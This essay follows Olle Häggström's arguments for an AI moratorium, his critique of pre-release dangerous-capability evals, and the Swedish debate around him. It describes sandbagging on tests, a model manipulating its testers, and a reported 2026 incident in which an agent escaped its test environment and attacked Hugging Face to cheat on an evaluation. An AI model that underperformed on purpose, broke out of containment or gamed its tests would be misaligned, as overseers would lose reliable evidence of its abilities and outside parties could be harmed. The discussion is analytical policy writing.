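The companies show that a model is safe mainly through *evals*, tests for dangerous abilities that a developer usually runs before release. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's rules for these tests, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Testers grade a model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, which includes escaping and doing AI research. The worst grade determines what OpenAI may do with the model. Anthropic and Google have similar schemes. Häggström acknowledges that no released model has caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mostly because models have not yet been capable enough to test the procedure seriously.

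Häggström objects that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. Users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. Engineers do not test a bridge under every possible load either, but they can use theory to predict how it will behave under the loads they haven't tested, and nobody has an equally good theory of neural networks.

A clever model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in tests. Testers can trust the results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving them, which Häggström calls largely circular and, strictly speaking, useless. That overstates the problem, because a model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can. The objection is still serious, because sandbagging casts doubt on tests in which a model shows no dangerous ability, and a company needs that result before a release.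 In the second version of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI listed sandbagging among the abilities it hoped to develop tests for but did not yet test. Häggström took this as very close to an admission that the approach does not work.

His remaining objection is that testing is already a form of deployment, because the testers have to run the model. A model that was dangerously good at manipulating people could begin by manipulating the testers.

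An incident in July 2026 supported this objection, because a test itself exposed an outside company to harm, though not through manipulation. According to Fortune (2026), an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attempt to cheat on an internal evaluation.

The incident is weaker evidence of sandbagging, because the agent was trying to raise its score, but cheating makes a score as unreliable as sandbagging does. A defender of evals could reply that tests are partly meant to reveal dangerous tendencies, as this one did, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. That reply is fair for models that people can still contain. Häggström worries about the first model that people cannot contain, which nobody will be able to identify in advance.

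### Why the companies keep going

Häggström rules out ignorance as an explanation. In 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Häggström admits that guessing at other people's psychology can be unfair, and then offers four explanations which he thinks all contribute:

- Each company reasons that if it does not build the technology, someone else will. In 2019 Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project.
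- Each believes that humanity is better off if it gets to superintelligence before the others. OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI out of distrust of OpenAI.
- Company culture has a macho streak, a confidence that "we can handle it" and will solve alignment in time.
- The market rewards speed.

He insists that none of this excuses the companies. He compares them to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

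Anthropic has used the first explanation as an argument against pausing alone. In June 2026 the company published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on AI that speeds up AI research. Häggström (2026) recounts in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models and the development of stronger ones. But it refused to pause alone, because competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up. Häggström does not try to refute this, and concludes that if no company will stop by itself, governments will have to stop them all.

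### Two open letters and a moratorium

He had been moving towards that position for some time. In March 2023 he still called slowing AI by law precarious, but he thought that technical solutions to the safety problems were just as precarious and that humanity needed time to find them. The same month he signed Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to step in if the labs did not do so quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. Altman's statement in February had said that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the letter said that this point had come. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's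 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect AI research in general or products already on the market.

The second letter, a single sentence released by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because it calls for no particular action, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could all sign it and carry on as before. Häggström still thinks the two letters helped make the subject respectable in politics. That November, the United States, China, the EU and others signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. Häggström was delighted, though he noted that the declaration was not binding.

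He has since called for much more than a six-month pause. He wants strict regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Based on polls, he thinks a silent majority in the West already wants to slow the race, and he hopes it will mobilise.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström (May 2026) sorted the ways of avoiding an AI catastrophe into three groups. Progress might stall at some technical obstacle before AI can overpower humanity. Alignment might turn out to be much easier than expected. Or humanity might stop the race through a *moratorium*, an enforced halt to building more powerful AI, either indefinitely or until someone has shown that it is safe to continue. He allows for combinations. For example, an obstacle could delay superintelligence until 2070 and give researchers the decades they need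 to solve alignment.

He takes the first two possibilities seriously. Steep growth curves usually flatten eventually, though he sees no strong reason to expect that soon. He is also more hopeful about easy alignment than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mainly because he thinks everyone may be confused about so hard a question. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* largely dismisses the possibility. But he is not willing to bet humanity's future on either. He argues that people who oppose a moratorium are making that bet, and asks them to say how likely they think each possibility is.

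Häggström would oppose letting the companies proceed even if alignment were solved. He thinks people would still have a right not to have their lives uprooted without their consent. A few owners of obedient machines might gain enormous power, or people might gradually lose their influence as AI took over their roles. He is also unsure whether life could keep its meaning if machines did everything. Bostrom tried to show that it could in *Deep Utopia* (2024), but Häggström finds the worlds in that book so weird that a reader could take them as proof of the opposite. His position answers a charge from Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement, that safety advocates will join the race as soon as they consider alignment solved. Häggström describes this charge in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

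### The case against a halt

Häggström's challenge leaves out opponents who doubt both that progress will stall and that alignment is easy, but still oppose a moratorium because they think it would restrain only careful developers. Mathias Sundin, an entrepreneur and former Liberal member of the Swedish parliament, made a similar argument in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* in April 2023. FUF's *Week 15* (2023), a digest of Swedish opinion pages, summarises his view that democracies lead in AI and that a pause would let China and Russia catch up or even overtake them.

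Häggström (2023) replied that such talk fuels the race, and that it was prejudice to assume that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to cooperate against a catastrophe. He later added that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world. That is surely true, but by his own account the American companies do not want to destroy it either, and they are racing anyway. Good intentions in Beijing would therefore not be enough, and each side would have to be able to check on the other. Tracking large concentrations of computing power, as proposed in the pause letter, could be a start, but Häggström leaves the design of a treaty aside in his ethics paper.

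Adam Cwejman, political editor of the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*, doubts that anyone could impose a halt. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) recalls a podcast conversation in which Cwejman listed the political and market forces against a halt and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström accepts that these obstacles exist but does not accept that they are insurmountable, since nobody has really tried. He had made much the same argument as Cwejman in 2021, and changed his mind because the danger had come to look greater rather than because he now thought a halt would be easy.

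Other opponents stress the benefits that a halt would sacrifice. Häggström calls the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun *accelerationists*, who fear that excessive caution will slow or prevent the flourishing that AI could bring. Sundin likewise warned of breakthroughs that would never happen. Häggström agrees that AI has enormous potential, but he uses the taxi example to argue that the possible loss dwarfs the gain. This answer is convincing for a six-month pause. An indefinite moratorium would do far more harm, for instance to people whom AI-designed medicines might have saved, and he does not estimate that harm. Aaronson's argument that AI might prevent other catastrophes is even harder to answer, because it implies that a halt would also put humanity's survival at risk. Häggström's only reply is his judgement that the current danger from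 AI is far too high.

Critics also attack that judgement. Sundin called the danger "pure speculation" and put the probability that AGI destroys humanity at zero, arguing that people will prevent it. Häggström pointed out that they will do so only if they take the danger seriously. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (2023) argues more moderately for better governance, transparent research and attention to AI's actual effects instead of alarm about theoretical risks. Much of that is compatible with a moratorium, but the paper gives superintelligence a much lower priority than Häggström does.

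Häggström sees uncertainty as a reason to stop sooner. Nobody can identify the last safe moment to stop, so humanity will stop either too early or too late, and he would much rather it were too early. A sceptic can answer that the labs ignored the call to pause at GPT-4 and that several generations of stronger models have not ended the world. Häggström's Trinity example suggests he would reply that the people who ordered the 1945 test took a risk even though the atmosphere did not ignite, because they did not know that it couldn't.

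## Häggström in the Swedish debate on AI

The companies Häggström wants to stop are American, but he has done much of his arguing in Swedish newspapers, magazines, lecture halls and podcasts. His opponents there dispute how great the danger is and whether Sweden should spend time on it.

### Moa Johansson and the limits of scaling

In the spring of 2023, shortly after Häggström signed the letter calling for a pause, the University of Gothenburg's magazine, *GU Journal*, interviewed him and Moa Johansson, an associate professor of data science and AI at Chalmers and the university. Johansson had co-written an op-ed in *Göteborgs-Posten* that accused him of scaremongering. In the resulting article, *AI*, he says AGI might be 20 or 30 years away because of limitations nobody has noticed yet, but he thinks it is more likely to arrive within a decade, or even the following year.

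Johansson called ChatGPT impressive but nowhere near general intelligence. She attributed its fluency to the enormous amount of text it was trained on and to the many people, often in low-wage countries, whom companies had hired to rate its answers. Developers were improving such models largely by building bigger neural networks and training them on more data, but she said it was "not a given" that this would lead to superintelligence.

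Johansson was right about that, but Häggström had not said that it was a given. He had allowed for hidden limitations, and his argument needs only a substantial chance that progress continues. Their real disagreement was about how large that chance was, and neither gave the magazine much reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Johansson also said that language models were not conscious and that no scientific evidence suggested they wanted to take humanity's place. Whether they are conscious does not affect his argument, since a machine can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Her point about evidence was stronger in 2023, when most known cases of models deceiving people came from staged tests.

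Johansson and Häggström both wanted legislation. Johansson wanted companies to take responsibility for their products and training data, while Häggström wanted an international agreement banning this kind of research indefinitely, with rules as strict as those against the spread of nuclear weapons. He had little hope for the AI Act, the EU law that was then moving towards adoption and would apply in Sweden. He predicted that it would be out of date before it took effect, and said it would not have stopped OpenAI's GPT models even if the United States had belonged to the EU.

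### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Johansson's own worries were fraud, fake information, political influence campaigns and the models' energy use. Most of these belong to what Häggström calls *AI ethics*, the study of harms from existing technology. He distinguishes it from *AI safety*, which deals mainly with AI that could take control from humans. In his June 2024 paper on the relation between the two fields, he writes that he has taught AI ethics and sat on committees about it, but that his heart is in AI safety.

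The ethicists object that attention and money are limited. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm, and the following year Jack Stilgoe complained in *Science* that AI safety takes all the attention. Meredith Whittaker dismisses existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". If she is right, the time legislators spend on it leaves them less time to help people whom biased algorithms are hurting now.

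Häggström replies that the number of hours may not be fixed. AI safety and AI ethics can be seen as two parts of a larger field, the study of AI's effects on society. If that field's budget is fixed, ethics loses whatever safety gains. But alarm about extinction might also enlarge the budget, and if enough of the increase reaches ethics, both gain. He cites two preliminary studies. Erich Grunewald examined several measures of attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics. Häggström does not consider either study conclusive, since much else happened in 2023. But they make it hard to keep asserting as a known fact that the safety debate harms the ethicists' cause.

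His explanation of why ethicists reject existential risk is weaker. He says that they seldom give reasons and that the reasons they do give don't withstand scrutiny, citing his October 2023 panel debate with Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University. He then offers psychological explanations, which he calls the most speculative part of the paper. He suggests that ethicists who open every talk with a joke about *The Terminator* may come to believe it, and that those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may have trouble with a danger that would kill everyone. He also blames his own side for making the problem sound less urgent than it is by talking so much about people who might live millions of years from now.

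One debate, judged by one of the debaters, is weak evidence about a whole field. It is also odd to diagnose one's opponents in a paper that calls for peace with them. Häggström thinks ethicists and safety researchers should unite against the accelerationists, who want to develop AI faster. He was encouraged by a US Senate hearing in September 2024, where two witnesses from each of the two camps agreed that AI needs regulation, that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that whistleblowers need protection.

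### The Nobel prizes and the AI Commission

On 10 December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton received the Nobel Prize in Physics and Demis Hassabis a share of the chemistry prize, both for work connected with AI. In *Nobeldagen! Nu med AI-tema!*, Häggström (2024) introduced an article he had published that day in *Kvartal* about Hinton's change of mind on AI. Hinton left a well-paid post at Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. When the academy announced the physics prize, he told the press conference that he worried about systems becoming more intelligent than humans and eventually taking control. Hinton and Hassabis were also the first and third signatories of the one-sentence letter about extinction, which Häggström had signed too. Häggström found this piquant, because Alfred Nobel's will reserves the prizes for those who have done humanity the greatest good.

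Häggström promised his blog readers that the article would also have a little about the splashing in "den svenska ankdammen", the Swedish duck pond, a mocking expression for a small and inward-looking public life. He listed Carl-Henric Svanberg and Erik Slottner among the people who appear in it. Svanberg, an industrialist, chaired the AI Commission, which the government had appointed a year earlier to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI. Slottner, the minister for public administration, received the commission's proposals from Svanberg at a press conference, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government* (2024). Neither man appears to have answered Häggström in public.

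The commission's report was unlikely to satisfy Häggström. The AI Commission (2024) finished more than seven months early because it considered important political decisions urgent. It found that Sweden was falling behind, citing an international index in which the country had dropped from 17th to 25th place in a year. Its *Roadmap for Sweden* opens with the same two Nobel prizes to illustrate how much AI can do for science, but that passage omits Hinton's warning. In the introduction, the commission acknowledges that some people fear AI might develop a will of its own and threaten human existence, and it lists existential risks among the security issues. But it responds that the future is not fated and that a "passive and reactive approach" is the most dangerous one.

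Like the commission, Häggström believes that the future is open and that passivity is dangerous, but by passivity he means letting the companies carry on, while the commission means adopting their products too slowly. The commission's argument makes sense for hospitals and tax offices, which can lose a good deal by waiting, but it has no bearing on whether anyone should build a superintelligence. In the commission's defence, the government had asked it about AI in Sweden, and Sweden cannot halt a race between American companies by itself.

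The commission had seven high-level experts and eleven members, counting Svanberg, and Häggström was not among them. One member, Mathias Sundin, had called the danger pure speculation in 2023. In *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) also criticized the commission, from the ethics side, for not asking whether AI is the right tool in the first place. Dignum, whom Häggström had debated the year before, thus objected to the same report, but for a different reason.

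### Adam Cwejman and the cast die

In January 2026 the columnist Nette Wermeld Enström wrote two pieces about AI for *Opulens*, a Swedish web magazine. The first was about insiders who had begun to warn of the dangers, above all the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the second she drew on Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people are free and often deceive themselves to escape the responsibility of freedom. She saw the same self-deception in the idea that ever more capable AI is inevitable.

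Häggström took up her argument in an essay for the magazine because he had recently heard the same idea in a podcast conversation with Adam Cwejman, whom he found unusually knowledgeable for a journalist. Cwejman thought the outcome was already decided. Häggström objected that nobody had yet tried to overcome the obstacles to a halt, and that people can still choose not to build a superintelligence that could threaten civilisation, since none exists yet.

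This reply shows that Cwejman's conclusion was premature, but not that it was false, since forces that nobody has tested may turn out to be as strong as they look. A better argument for Häggström is that resignation helps to bring about what it predicts. If everyone who fears superintelligence decides that resistance is futile, the companies will meet no resistance. In a later post he says he has no patience with fatalists who call a halt literally impossible.

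Häggström's essay does not address what Cwejman's doubt means in practice for Sweden. It ends by calling for strong interventions from "legislators and other societal actors", but does not say what the Swedish parliament should do about a few thousand developers in northern California. Parliament could press for an international treaty or stricter EU rules, though Häggström doubted in 2023 that EU rules would be enough.

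Häggström thinks most people who do nothing about AI risk deny the danger rather than feel resigned to it. They usually believe either that machines cannot surpass humans or that a superior machine would not want to harm them. He counters the second belief by pointing to how humans, the most intelligent species so far, treat pigs and chickens.

### Saying that it may happen and saying that it will

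The article in the Gothenburg magazine said that Häggström "predicts disaster", a description he rejects. In May 2026 he wrote that people sometimes accuse him of being a prophet who shouts from the rooftops that everyone is going to die. He answers that they confuse the claim that something will happen with the claim that it might. He believes there is a substantial risk of an AI catastrophe within about a decade, but he does not claim that it will occur.

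He compares this to fire insurance. People insure a house because it might burn down, and nobody takes the policy as a forecast that it will. Yet he says he has met several professors of science and technology who had great difficulty distinguishing a possibility from a forecast. In a footnote, he adds that while he was typing that paragraph, his phone alerted him to a new op-ed by a professor, whom he doesn't name, in a newspaper he doesn't name either, attacking him based on exactly this confusion.

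Häggström had complained of a similar mistake two years earlier. In the magazine *Quillette*, Sundin had quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who said on Swedish radio in August 2023 that AI would "probably" wipe out humanity fairly soon. Sundin commented that Tegmark had offered no ifs or buts, only "the promise of certain doom". Häggström (2024) pointed out that "probably" is not "certain", but Sundin was not wholly wrong, because Tegmark was still predicting that this was more likely than not to happen.

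Häggström's own position in 2021 was different. He put the risk at 10 per cent, and someone with that estimate expects humanity to survive but can still want to insure against extinction. The difference between expecting extinction and insuring against it matters less as the estimate rises, and his has risen. Insurance is also an imperfect comparison, because a householder pays a small premium based on long records of house fires, whereas a moratorium would be expensive and there are no records of extinctions caused by AI.

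Another difficulty is that no outcome could disprove the bare claim that there is a risk. If humanity survives to 2040, Häggström can say it was lucky. A critic therefore needs to know how large he thinks the risk is, and why.

### Fifty researchers and their P(doom)

In November 2026 Henning Eklund, a reporter at the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, asked researchers for their *P(doom)*, the field's term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Specifically, he asked how likely it was that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. About fifty researchers in relevant fields replied. Häggström (2026) writes in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra* that their answers varied widely.

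The definition affects the answers. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 2060 could be very worried and still give a low figure. But a future in which people survive under machine rule counts as doom.

Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero. According to Eklund, he reasoned that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can intentionally get around safety measures, hide their intentions or act in ways that humans cannot control. Häggström allows that Eklund's report may not do Papapetrou justice, but he finds two mistakes in this reasoning. First, he thinks it bizarre to say that nobody has shown such abilities after the attack on Hugging Face that summer, and he wonders whether Papapetrou reads the news. Second, he argues that the lack of a clear demonstration does not make the probability zero. If the football club IFK Göteborg was about to play Hammarby and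 had not clearly shown that it could beat so good a team this late in the season, nobody would conclude that its chance of winning was zero.

The second objection is decisive. Papapetrou's answer covers every system built before 2050, so even if he were right about all existing systems, the lack of a demonstration today could not rule out every future one. The first objection is good but less complete. An agent that breaks out of a closed test environment has bypassed a safety measure, but the breakout alone does not show that it can hide its intentions.

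Eklund noticed that the three highest figures all came from mathematicians at Chalmers, Häggström, Torbjörn Lundh and Johan Wästlund, and wrote to ask them why. Häggström answered that he would not claim mathematicians generally see more clearly than others, but suggested that if many of the other respondents worked in computer science, something might be holding them back. Funding for AI research collapsed in 1974–1980 and again in 1987–1993, now known as the AI winters, and people afterwards blamed researchers who had promised too much. Häggström thinks this created a taboo against speculating about future AI, which is strongest in the computer science departments where most of the research took place. He says it persists even though most of the researchers who went through the winters have retired or died. Anyone who refuses to discuss AI more advanced than today's can easily come to assume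 that progress is about to stop, which makes the risk look negligible.

He calls his evidence for this explanation "anecdotal" and says he cannot be certain. Some cases also fit it poorly. Hinton, for example, worked through both AI winters and is among the most outspoken in warning about AI. Even a correct explanation of why computer scientists avoid the subject would not show that their estimates are wrong.

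Wästlund preferred to credit a mathematical way of thinking. As a schoolboy in the 1980s he wrote a short program that played five-in-a-row. It scored each empty square by how well a move there would build its own line or block the opponent's, then played the highest-scoring move without looking ahead. Yet it surprised him and his classmates, who felt that it was planning and guessing their intentions. He later experimented with cellular automata, toy worlds on a grid with a few simple rules, and saw patterns arise that copied themselves until they filled the screen. These experiences, along with mathematical proofs that self-reproducing machines are possible, led him to conclude that people underestimate whatever they have not yet seen. This may explain why Wästlund worries, but computer scientists also know about simple programs and cellular automata, so it does not explain why they worry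 less.

The pattern is unlikely to be pure chance. If exactly fifty people answered and these three were the only Chalmers mathematicians among them, the probability that a random ranking would put them in the top three places is one in 19,600. With five Chalmers mathematicians in the sample, the probability that three of them would take those places is about one in 2,000. But Eklund found the pattern after looking at the answers, and a reporter looking for coincidences among fifty people could find many different ones. More importantly, the three are not independent. Wästlund has known the other two for many years and says he cannot rule out that they have influenced one another, although they seldom meet over coffee. A newspaper's selection of fifty researchers shows that experts disagree widely, but it cannot establish what mathematicians in general believe or who is right.

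### Influence on policy and opinion

Häggström has occasionally had politicians' attention, but there is little evidence that he has changed Swedish policy. Max Andersson, then a Swedish member of the European Parliament, hosted a talk by him on the risks of AI and how to manage them, according to the poster *Artificial Intelligence*. Chalmers scheduled a public conversation between Häggström and Anders Ådahl, a Centre Party member of parliament and deputy chair of its committee on industry and trade, for 11 September 2026, two days before the general election. In its announcement, *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026), Chalmers describes Ådahl as one of the few members who have raised AI and asks why voters had heard so little about it in the campaign. This lack of discussion suggests that Häggström has not had a large influence on the parties.

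Häggström gives some credit to the two open letters of 2023 for making politicians abroad willing to discuss catastrophe, but he was one of very many signatories. In November 2025 he started his English-language blog to reach new audiences. In *Crunch Time for Humanity* (Häggström, 2025), he told his Swedish readers that the old blog would continue, perhaps with somewhat less about AI.

Swedish public opinion is closer to Häggström's views than government policy is. In a 2026 survey by the think tank Futurion, 51 per cent of Swedes said that oversight of AI was insufficient, while 10 per cent said that current regulation was enough. Only 23 per cent believed that AI developers act in society's interest. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* also reports strong support for an emergency stop and for independent evaluation before a product's release, both of which resemble measures he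 has called for. But the survey does not show where people got these views, and Swedes ranked AI only 15th among 19 problems facing society. Their greatest worries about AI, at 72 per cent each, were bots that defraud people and sexualised deepfakes of children. These worries are much closer to the dangers Johansson described in 2023 than to a machine taking control.
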